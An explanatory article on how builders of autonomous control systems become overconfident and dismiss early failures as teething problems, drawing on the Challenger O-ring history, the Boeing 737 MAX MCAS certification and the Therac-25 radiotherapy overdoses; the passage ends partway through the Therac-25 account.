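# Overconfidence in autonomous control systems and the dismissal of early failures as teething problems

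## What an early failure can mean

An autonomous control system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include the controller of a driverless train, a radiotherapy machine that sets its own beam, a robotaxi, and an AI agent (a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software). An early failure is a dangerous or unintended action by such a system during testing or soon after it enters use.

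People who build and run these systems commonly call early failures "teething problems". The phrase implies that the failures happen because the system is new and will stop after repairs, practice or training. Builders and operators often keep the system running because they expect this, and quite often they are right. In other cases, which can look the same on the day of the first incident, the early failures came from a defect that later killed people. The builders in those cases were overconfident, in that they were more certain of the system than their record of being right justified.

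### Fault, failure and harm

In everyday speech, "failure" can refer to several things that engineers distinguish. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. A fault is the cause, such as a wrong line of code or a cracked sensor mount. The fault leads to the failure through an error, which is a wrong internal state, such as a stored position that is two metres off. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input or condition activates it. An error can also cause no failure if the program overwrites the bad value before anything depends on it.

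A robot that drives where it should not has failed, even if nobody is there to be hurt. A failure that could have caused serious harm, but did not because of chance or a person's intervention, is a near miss. It is as good evidence of a fault as an accident would have been.

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error. Investigators observe the failure but have to infer the fault, and they can infer the wrong one. The same paper adds that failures often turn out, on later examination, to have been caused by several faults together.

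### Why the trouble often does pass

Reliability engineers plot a product's failure rate against its age. The rate is the chance that an item that has survived so far will fail in the next interval. The textbook plot is shaped like a bathtub. The rate starts high and falls during the teething period, stays flat for a long time while failures happen at random, and rises again as parts wear out.

The early failure rate can fall without any repairs. Suppose a manufacturer ships 1,000 controllers, of which 50 have a bad solder joint. Each month, a controller with a bad joint has a 20% chance of failing, compared with 0.1% for a sound one. In the first month about 11 units fail, or 1.1%. A year later most of the bad units have failed, and the monthly rate among the remaining 940 or so is below 0.2%, although no individual controller has improved. Manufacturers use this effect in burn-in, where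 they run new parts before delivery, sometimes under extra stress, so that the weak ones fail before they reach customers.

A system's failure rate can also fall because people find faults and remove them, which engineers call reliability growth. Software has no physical parts, and every copy has the same faults, but one correction can reach every copy. Testers also first find the faults that ordinary use triggers every day.

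The evidence for the complete bathtub curve is weaker than its fame suggests. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a report from United Airlines to the US Defense Department, sorted airline components into six patterns of failure by age. Only 4% of the items followed the bathtub curve, and 89% had no wear-out zone at all, according to Reliamag's *The Six Failure Patterns*. But while the wear-out phase is usually missing, early failures are common. The largest group, 68% in Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy*, followed the infant mortality pattern, in which the failure rate starts high and then falls. (Accendo gives these as shares of failures, where Reliamag counts items.) With the 4% added, nearly three-quarters of the items had something like teething troubles, so a mechanic who expects a new pump to settle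 down has decent odds of being right. The data date from 1968, though, as STLE's *Failure probability curves* points out, and they describe aircraft parts, which are a different kind of thing from control software.

Design errors in particular do not follow the curve. A weak solder joint affects only some units and makes them fail early, whereas a design error is present in every unit, so discarding the ones that fail leaves the rest just as exposed. A design error may also cause failures only under rare conditions. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when engineers cannot systematically reproduce its activation, and they judge that most development faults left in large, complex software are elusive because they are triggered by rare combinations of internal state and external requests. Testing contributes to this by removing the faults that show up often and leaving the others,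 so the overall failure rate can fall substantially while the worst fault remains. A fault triggered once in ten thousand hours need not appear in the first hundred or be gone after the first thousand.

Running a system for longer does not fix a bad specification either. If the designers decided that a robot may cross a walkway whenever its sensors detect nobody, and the sensors cannot pick up a person crouching, the fault will persist because every component already works as intended. Designers sometimes make such decisions knowingly, to save money or gain performance, and recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably. Repairs can also introduce new faults. Avižienis and colleagues class maintenance as a form of development, open to the same mistakes.

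### Three claims in one phrase

"It is a teething problem" is too loose to check as it stands. It packs together three claims that somebody could check:

1. The people responsible know the cause.
2. The planned repair or training removes that cause.
3. Until then, the harm that a repeat could do is bounded.

In an invented example, a warehouse leases a robot that carries 400 kg shelving units along marked lanes. In its first month, the robot twice drives into the staff walkway. The first time, the walkway happens to be empty. The second time, a packer sees the robot coming and steps back in time. Both events are near misses. The supplier's technician finds dust on the navigation camera's lens, cleans it, and writes "teething problem" in the log.

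So far, dust is only a hypothesis. The technician can test it by putting dust back on the lens, with the floor closed, and watching whether the robot leaves its lane. If it reliably does, the cause is known well enough. If it does not, dust may have played no part in the incursions. Perhaps both happened at the change of shift, when two hundred phones crowd the wireless network and the robot's map updates arrive late. Or perhaps the robot leaves its lane only when a dirty lens and a late update occur together, in which case testing either one alone would not reproduce the failure.

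If dust did cause the failure, cleaning the lens is only a temporary fix, because the warehouse will produce more. A sealed housing would be a better repair, as would a program that stops the robot when the image degrades. The technician would then have to repeat the dusty trial with the repair in place. For statistical reasons, two weeks without a failure on the ordinary floor is weaker evidence than it seems. If the robot steers by a learned model and the planned fix is more training, the supplier needs to show that the training changed this behaviour under these conditions, which a better average score would not establish.

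The claim about harm concerns the weeks before the repair arrives. A steel barrier along the walkway bounds the harm, as does a speed limit low enough for a bumper switch to stop the robot before it injures anyone. The packer's reflexes and the lack of injuries so far do not bound it. The size of the bounded harm matters too. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is similar in size to the benefit of the service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater or beyond comparison. A failure that dents a shelf is minor, and one that crushes a packer is catastrophic.

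The three answers need not agree. The warehouse can reasonably run the robot behind a barrier before anyone knows the cause, and may find the cause sooner by doing so. If there is no barrier, the warehouse has reason to park the robot until it is repaired, even if the cause is well understood and a proven repair is due next month. The technician's phrase is unhelpful because it would fit both situations equally well.

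### Normalization of deviance

An organisation can fail these checks for years without anyone in it feeling that they have lowered a standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance for this and set it out in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) gives her definition as the gradual process through which unacceptable practices or standards become acceptable. As people repeat them without catastrophe, they become the social norm. The part at issue was a rubber seal, not an autonomous control system, but Challenger is still the standard case because it is so well documented.

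The shuttle's boosters were stacks of steel segments, and a pair of O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas in. According to the Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, neither NASA nor the boosters' maker, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch those rings at all. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches, and the readiness review for the next flight did not mention it. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and cited a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5%. In January 1985, on the coldest launch to that date (53°F at the joint), gas blew past primary rings and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol concluded that this was "not desirable but is acceptable". That April, a primary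 ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed, and the backup ring behind it eroded as well. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal hold meant to last until engineers resolve a problem or can show that it will not recur. He then waived it for six flights in a row. On 23 January 1986, somebody marked the problem as closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy later called an error. Five days later, with its temperature at 31°F, a joint in the right booster failed, and all seven crew members died.

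Judged by the three claims, the O-rings were never a teething problem. The Commission concluded that neither organisation fully understood how the joint sealed. One remedy made matters worse. To make sure the rings were seated, engineers raised the pressure of the pre-launch leak test in steps, although they knew that the test blew holes in the protective putty and that gas jets through such holes did the damage. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with trouble in a nozzle joint went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. In December 1982 NASA formally stopped counting on the backup ring to limit the harm, but both organisations went on relying on it. The fault was also triggered by cold, which is rare in Florida. All four flights with joints at 63°F or colder had shown heat damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or warmer, but the night before the launch the managers compared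 only the flights with damage, which don't show this pattern on their own.

Vaughan explained how competent people came to accept the damage. In her account, each round followed a routine: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement, a review of the evidence, an official acceptance of the risk, and a launch. Each review compared the new damage with what the previous round had accepted, so everyone could miss how far the limit had moved from the original expectation of no damage. Her publisher, the University of Chicago Press, quotes her finding that each departure from prediction "was redefined as an acceptable risk". In a July 1985 memorandum, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the accepted position in almost the same words as the teething explanation. It was "to fly without fear of failure" while design studies led towards a solution, and he called it mistaken.

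Normalization is easy to confuse with overconfidence. Overconfidence is a belief that one designer can hold before the system has ever run, whereas normalization is a process that takes repetition and a group, and changes the standard by which people judge the next event. The two can reinforce each other, since every flight that returns makes the belief look more justified.

A deliberate gamble differs from both because the gambler knows the danger, weighs the possible loss against the gain, and goes ahead. Vaughan expected to find gamblers at NASA because the Commission's report had made her picture "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives she found people who followed their procedures consistently. The shuttle kept returning, so their fixes seemed to work.

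The Commission was harsher. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre that managed the boosters, it concluded that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. Most of the dispute is over which of the two was true, because a manager who should have known but did not was not gambling. The Commission found that the people who took the final launch decision were unaware of the recent O-ring history, so it is hard to argue that they knowingly gambled on it. Mulloy's case is less clear. He knew the history and signed the waivers, though his testimony about margins and test data suggests that he believed in them. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, called the whole pattern "a kind of Russian roulette". The phrase implies a knowing gamble, but he went on to describe people lowering their standards a little after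 each flight because they had got away with it.

The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because penalties may deter a gambler but do little to someone who sincerely thinks the system is safe. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies and concede a further difficulty: before any disaster, an organisation that is normalizing a danger can look just like one that is learning and adapting. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether changes in a company's safety rules follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or what competitors do, which would suggest normalization. The O-ring files allow a cruder check that needs no knowledge of motives, which is to list the successive erosion limits in order with the evidence that justified each one. The limit starts at no erosion and rises,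 and much of the evidence is that the previous flight had come back.

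## How designers become too sure before the system runs

Designers can be too sure of a system before it has run at all, because they have already decided how often it will fail and what people will do when it does. Their confidence can come from the good record of an earlier model, tests under the conditions they expect, a hazard analysis built on their own assumptions, and the belief that a human will correct any failure. All four played a part in the design of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

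### How good engineers' estimates are

A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Hynes and Vanmarcke published a small test of engineers' calibration in 1976. Seven eminent geotechnical engineers predicted how high a trial embankment could rise before the clay under it failed. Each also gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

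If seven calibrated engineers had each judged a different embankment, all seven would have missed only once in 128 tries. These seven judged the same one, though, so a single oddity in the clay could have misled them all. The exercise shows that eminent engineers can be much too sure of a number, but it can't show how often that happens or whether people who write control software are better or worse.

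Estimates of the risk of losing a space shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Presidential Commission's report on Challenger, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight. Managers put it at 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect one loss. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was about 22% by the engineers' estimate and 0.025% by the managers'. Two shuttles were lost in the program's 135 flights.

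The managers could have started from the record of earlier rockets, as NASA's range safety officer had, counting 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for mature rockets, and that special care over parts and inspection could perhaps bring it a little below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people and that, for a crewed vehicle, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or ought to be.

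Engineers did not agree among themselves either. Those at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, estimated the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers at the Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300, and a consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Feynman based his estimate on the engines' history. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of those failures came in the first half, so the engines were becoming more reliable. He still allowed for at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of such a failure was at least 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding the problems that engineers knew about but had not solved.

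Feynman's comparison is not a calibration study. He gathered many of his figures in informal interviews after the accident, when hindsight may have made the engineers more pessimistic than they had been before. He also suspected that some of the managers' optimism was for show, so any figures they gave Congress or the press may not have been the ones they believed.

### What MCAS did

The fullest account of the 737 MAX is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its harshest judgements deserve some caution. But much of its evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and test notes,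 and other investigators reached similar conclusions about Boeing's dealings with its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. The 737 dated from 1967 and sat too close to the ground for the engines to fit in the old position, so Boeing's engineers mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, engine thrust now tended to pitch it up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre pilots also felt the control column slacken where the rules require smooth resistance. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS.

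A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading was too high, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS would push the nose down during normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

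### The record of earlier models

The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft with half a century of service, and Boeing had already used MCAS on the KC-46A, an Air Force refuelling tanker. But the tanker's MCAS took readings from at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and had limited power to push the nose down. A pilot could override it by pulling back on the column. On the MAX, it used one sensor and could activate repeatedly, and pilots had to work through an emergency procedure to stop it. The tanker version's record, however good, came from a system with safeguards that the MAX lacked. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded that these differences made MCAS a novelty that Boeing should have highlighted to the FAA's technical staff.

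Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function. The House Committee accepts that this was technically accurate. But the Lion Air accident investigators pointed out that MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than Speed Trim did, and a Boeing email from May 2014 described Speed Trim itself as "not all that reliable".

Linking MCAS to Speed Trim also saved money. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of Speed Trim. The description is therefore poor evidence of what the engineers believed at the time. But according to the Committee, it helped to spread the idea within Boeing that pilots did not need to know about MCAS. A label chosen partly for commercial reasons could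 therefore make other employees more confident.

Boeing's lawyers replied in September 2020 that its employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name over many years, and had called it "new". The Committee did not dispute that Boeing had disclosed the system, but objected to how Boeing had described it. A finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general supports that objection. He found that the FAA had not made MCAS an area of emphasis because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would act only under limited conditions.

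### Tests and the hazard analysis

As first designed, MCAS could act only at high speed and above a certain angle of attack and G-force, the load that pilots feel in a hard turn. Airliners seldom fly like that, and a false reading from the angle sensor alone could not have triggered it. MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

About a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before. The flight tests had exposed a real handling problem, but the redesign also meant that a false sensor reading could affect the aircraft much more. Boeing did not redo its analyses of single and multiple failures.

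Boeing later told the FAA that, before certification, it had not used its simulators to evaluate the combinations of failures that could trigger MCAS by mistake, or how the resulting alarms would together affect a crew. Even a long test programme can leave out such cases, but Boeing had also shortened this one. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours from avionics regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check that changes have not broken anything.

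Confidence in a test also depends on what counts as passing. Feynman found that NASA's original rule for the shuttle's engines required two samples to each run without failure for twice the certified time. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA's engineers counted only a complete fracture, so by their standard no engine had failed. They eventually certified blades for up to 1,375 seconds at full power, although cracks had already appeared at that running time.

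A hazard analysis should catch what the tests miss by identifying what could go wrong and how bad it would be, but its results depend on the designers' assumptions. Boeing judged it extremely improbable that one angle sensor would be lost and the other would then give false readings. It did not analyse that case, although it had determined that a slow response by the pilots would be "potentially catastrophic". The crashes involved false readings from only one sensor. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, similarly left software errors out of their safety analysis.

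Aviation engineers grade the effects of a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. In the May 2014 email, a Boeing employee graded an MCAS failure as minor if a light warned the crew and major if it did not. Boeing's planned light would have shown only that MCAS had failed to activate, and Boeing dropped it in favour of the existing Speed Trim warning. Neither Boeing nor the FAA designated MCAS a safety-critical system, a designation that would have brought a more thorough review. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Committee in May 2019 that MCAS seemed to him to be safety-critical.

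Several Boeing engineers asked about possible problems with MCAS before certification. In December 2015, one asked whether it was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle sensor. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor gave faulty data. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, but it did not do so in either crash. That same month, a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept activating, and an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, "other then the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim, as later happened in the accidents.

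Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He told the Committee that he had relied on the programme's engineers. His approval was therefore not an independent check of their assumptions, and anyone further from the work who was reassured by it was still trusting those assumptions.

NASA's model of O-ring erosion had a related weakness. The engineers used reasonable physics to calculate the heat of the gas, but they estimated how much rubber it would erode from a curve fitted to data on a similar material. Feynman wrote, "There is nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer!" Actual erosion could be twice or half what the curve predicted.

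### The pilot as the last safeguard

Boeing's case for the safety of MCAS depended on pilots recognising and stopping an unwanted activation. The FAA assumed in its guidance that they would respond within four seconds. On 1 November 2012, about a year into the MAX programme, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. In at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, Boeing recorded this finding, gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and noted that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react could not stop the aircraft from overspeeding.

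One slow response is enough to show that the four-second figure could not establish that MCAS was safe, because even if most pilots react in time, the danger comes from the few who do not. It does not show how often airline crews would be slow. Boeing could have measured the spread of response times by running many ordinary crews through the failure, without warning them and with all the alarms sounding. It could also have limited what MCAS could do while the pilots worked out what was happening. Companies that test self-driving cars have relied on human supervisors in much the same way.

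The assumption was weaker still because most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. A few hours after the redesign was approved in 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the flight crew manual. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying, which had been a fair description of the earlier design. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the Committee could not determine whether the technical pilot did.

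Boeing had a strong financial reason to keep the training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Teal called training without a simulator a "design objective". The FAA approved this training and estimated that pilots could complete the computer-based course in about two hours.

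On more than 80% of the MAX fleet, pilots also lacked a working alert for when the two angle sensors disagreed. Boeing knew this by August 2017 and planned to fix the alert in 2020, but it did not tell the airlines before the first crash. The manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, defended the missing information at a hearing in October 2019. He said Boeing had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without loading them with details of its systems. This argument has some merit, because a manual can be too long to be useful. The Committee answered that the 2013 minutes recorded a different reason, the cost of certification and training. It could not establish whether Boeing's treatment of the manual and the simulator result was deliberate deception or poor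 judgement. Either way, Boeing was relying on pilots to respond to a system it had not explained to them.

### Who checked the work

The FAA lets manufacturers do much of their own certification by authorising some of their employees to act on the agency's behalf. A person paid by Boeing can therefore also represent the regulator. There are practical reasons for this, since the employees know the aircraft and the FAA has limited staff. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing.

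The FAA at first kept the right to approve two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated both approvals to Boeing in the months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's submission of the first analysis and delegated the approval. In January 2017 it rejected a version of the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version.

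The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with one another. Boeing had not updated the certification plans or some of the safety documents to describe MCAS's wider role after the redesign. None of the FAA's 88 issue papers on features of the MAX was specifically about MCAS. The panel believed that the technical staff would probably have required one if they had known how MCAS worked. It also believed that the paper would probably have exposed the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose.

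Boeing countered that it had told the FAA about the redesign many times and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS operate during flight tests. This may well be true, but seeing the system work with correct sensor data would not have shown them what it did with false data.

At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the ten-second simulator result. No rule required them to pass it on, and the Committee found no evidence that any of them did. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey shows that the FAA was relying on people whose independence was in doubt, though it doesn't show that pressure caused this particular silence.

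### The first crash and the months after it

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar fitted a refurbished angle sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer with a pair of switches. They landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but not the use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn how the previous crew had stopped the problem.

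The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. Thirteen minutes after take-off, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The captain had over 5,100 hours on 737s and the first officer more than 4,200.

On 6 November, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings causing the stabilizer to push the nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS, although the FAA had included the name in a draft before deleting it. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked about it.

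Some people also suspected that the airline and its crew were at fault. Lion Air had a poor safety record. Its mechanic had supplied photographs as proof of the sensor repair, but the investigators dismissed them because they showed a different aircraft. These failings did not explain why one bad sensor could trigger a system that repeatedly overrode the pilots. Daniel Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, told the Committee that it was presumptuous to claim that such accidents would not happen to US-trained pilots.

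In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if Boeing left MCAS unchanged, there could be 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the lifetime of the MAX fleet. It still let the MAX fly while Boeing designed a software fix and the FAA worked on validating it. Between the crashes, the FAA repeatedly defended this decision by saying it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft. In a draft review in February 2019, it found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS but no breach of its regulations.

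Rough arithmetic helps explain the decision to wait. If the 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years of flying, there would be one every two years, or about a 12% chance of a crash in any three months. The risk that winter would have been lower, because most of the aircraft had not been built yet. An official who expected a fix within months could have thought this tolerable. But even a fraction of 12% is a very high chance of losing an airliner full of people to a fault that the authorities already know about.

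By then the FAA had a good idea of the cause and Boeing was working on a repair, but they had not limited the harm the fault could do in the meantime. They were relying on pilots to remember a bulletin and act on it in time, which put the pilots in much the same position as the packer who had to jump clear of the warehouse robot. The two Lion Air flights gave them little reason for that trust, since one crew had needed a third pilot's help to recover from the same sensor fault and the other had not recovered.

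In January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material remained valid and that the system did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". It proposed that pilots need only read about MCAS. On 1 March the FAA replied that reading might not be enough and that Boeing was proceeding at its own risk.

Nine days later, on 10 March, an angle sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed after six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

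The House Committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had gambled with the public's safety after the first crash. That may overstate how much some of the people responsible knew about the risk. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, was responsible for knowing it, but he said in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the agency's estimate of 15 crashes. He also said that he did not know about the ten-second simulator result, which the Committee had made public five weeks earlier.

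Both organisations maintained that the certification had complied with the regulations. The Committee largely accepted this and took it as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. After the grounding there were again hopeful forecasts, this time that a simple change to MCAS would soon return the MAX to service. Eighteen months later it was still grounded, and investigators had found more safety problems.

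## How the first reports of harm are explained away

Within two weeks of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told airlines which system was involved. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave its first known overdose in June 1985, and four more patients were injured before anyone could make the machine repeat the fault, ten months later. By January 1987 it had massively overdosed six people, and three of them died from the effects. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, heard from the hospital after every one of these accidents. Until a hospital physicist reproduced the fault, AECL relied on four replies:

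- The machine cannot give an overdose.
- No other hospital has reported anything similar.
- Engineers have found a plausible cause, although they could not reproduce the failure.
- A repair has made the machine far safer.

These claims concern the design, the experience of other hospitals, the cause of one accident and the effect of one repair. AECL could check all of them, but the hospitals could check very little.

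*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) gives the fullest account. It draws on lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence because nobody officially investigated the accidents (Leveson, 1995, *Medical Devices*, an appendix to *Safeware*). Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about how AECL developed the software or controlled its quality, and they warn that the documents may contain mistakes. The record is therefore much better on what AECL told the hospitals than on why it did so.

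### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 treated shallow tissue with a beam of electrons and deeper tissue with X-rays, which it produced by firing the electrons at a target. The X-ray mode needed an electron current about 100 times stronger, because a cone-shaped filter that evened out the X-ray beam also absorbed most of it.

A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In the electron position, magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration. In the X-ray position, the target and the filter were in the beam's path. A third position, called field-light, held a mirror only for lining up the patient with an ordinary light, so no beam was supposed to come on. The danger was that the machine would fire the strong current meant for X-rays while the turntable was in one of the other two positions.

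Manufacturers traditionally prevented this with electromechanical interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the equipment is in place. AECL and a French partner had based the earlier Therac-20 on a machine that could run without a computer, and they kept its interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and chose to leave out some of that hardware. Software checks took over many of the interlocks' functions, and the computer read the turntable's position from three microswitches.

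An overdose was also hard to notice from the control room. A very intense beam saturated the chambers that measured the dose, so the console could show almost no dose after a huge one. The machine also stopped so often for harmless reasons that a stop was little sign of danger. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many of the messages were just "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. After a "treatment pause", the milder kind of stop, the operator could carry on by pressing the P key, up to five times in a row. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions. During her training she had heard of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

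### Two faults that depended on timing

Investigators eventually found two separate software faults. The first involved an operator correcting a typing mistake:

1. The operator types "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and moves to the bottom of the screen. The program marks the data as complete.
2. One part of the program loads the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the steering magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
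3. The operator sees the mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" and returns to the bottom before the eight seconds are over.
4. The program is supposed to look for such changes while it sets the magnets. Because of a coding error, it stops looking after the first of several short delays, so it misses this one.
5. A different part of the program reads the new entry and moves the turntable to the electron position.
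6. The screen shows the correct electron prescription and "beam ready", but the beam settings are still those for X-rays.

The software seems to have had no check that the turntable and the beam settings matched. The fault was a race condition, meaning that the result depended on which of several simultaneous tasks finished first. An operator had to make a correction quickly to trigger it, so practice made an accident more likely. An engineer who worked through the same steps at a careful pace would see nothing wrong.

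The second fault was in a check that should have kept the beam off while the turntable was out of place. While waiting for set-up to finish, the program ran a test routine several hundred times and added one to a counter each time. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter occupied a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button during that pass, with the turntable still in the field-light position, the beam could come on at full energy with nothing to spread it. Someone who repeated the operator's actions would almost always press the button on one of the other 255 passes, and the fault would not appear.

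After hearing about the Therac-25, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, discovered that the Therac-20 had the same editing fault. His centre taught radiotherapy students on a Therac-20. Whenever a new class started, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, then stopped for months. Borger found that the students edited the settings in unusual ways and that some of these edits set off the fault. The machine's protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on. Anyone watching the fuses could reasonably have called this a teething problem, since it faded as each class gained practice. But the fault remained in the software, and it killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits.

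### Marietta: an overdose is impossible

On 3 June 1985, a 61-year-old woman received electron treatment near her collarbone at the Kennestone centre in Marietta, Georgia, after surgery for breast cancer. She felt a "red-hot sensation" and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was not possible. *Fatal Dose*, a journalistic account of the accidents, reports that Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, told her he could not understand what might have done it. He then telephoned AECL to ask whether the machine could operate in electron mode without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers called back and said it could not.

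Still had asked almost exactly the right question, but the answer he got described how the machine was meant to work, and Leveson and Turner found no sign that AECL investigated at the time. About two weeks after the treatment, he noticed a reddened patch on the patient's back that matched the one on her chest, as if a burn had gone through her body. Her doctors had first attributed the redness to her disease or a normal reaction, and kept sending her for treatment on the same machine. The head of the department later explained that they had never seen an overdose of that size. Still estimated it at 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), compared with about 200 for a normal single dose. The patient lost her breast and the use of her arm.

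The clinic had no printed record of the treatment because the printing feature was switched off. The patient sued the hospital and AECL in the autumn of 1985. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration that nobody had reported the incident before the lawsuit reached it in March 1986, although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". A physicist at another hospital, citing Still, said AECL had received official notice in November 1985. AECL made no change to the machine in response to this accident.

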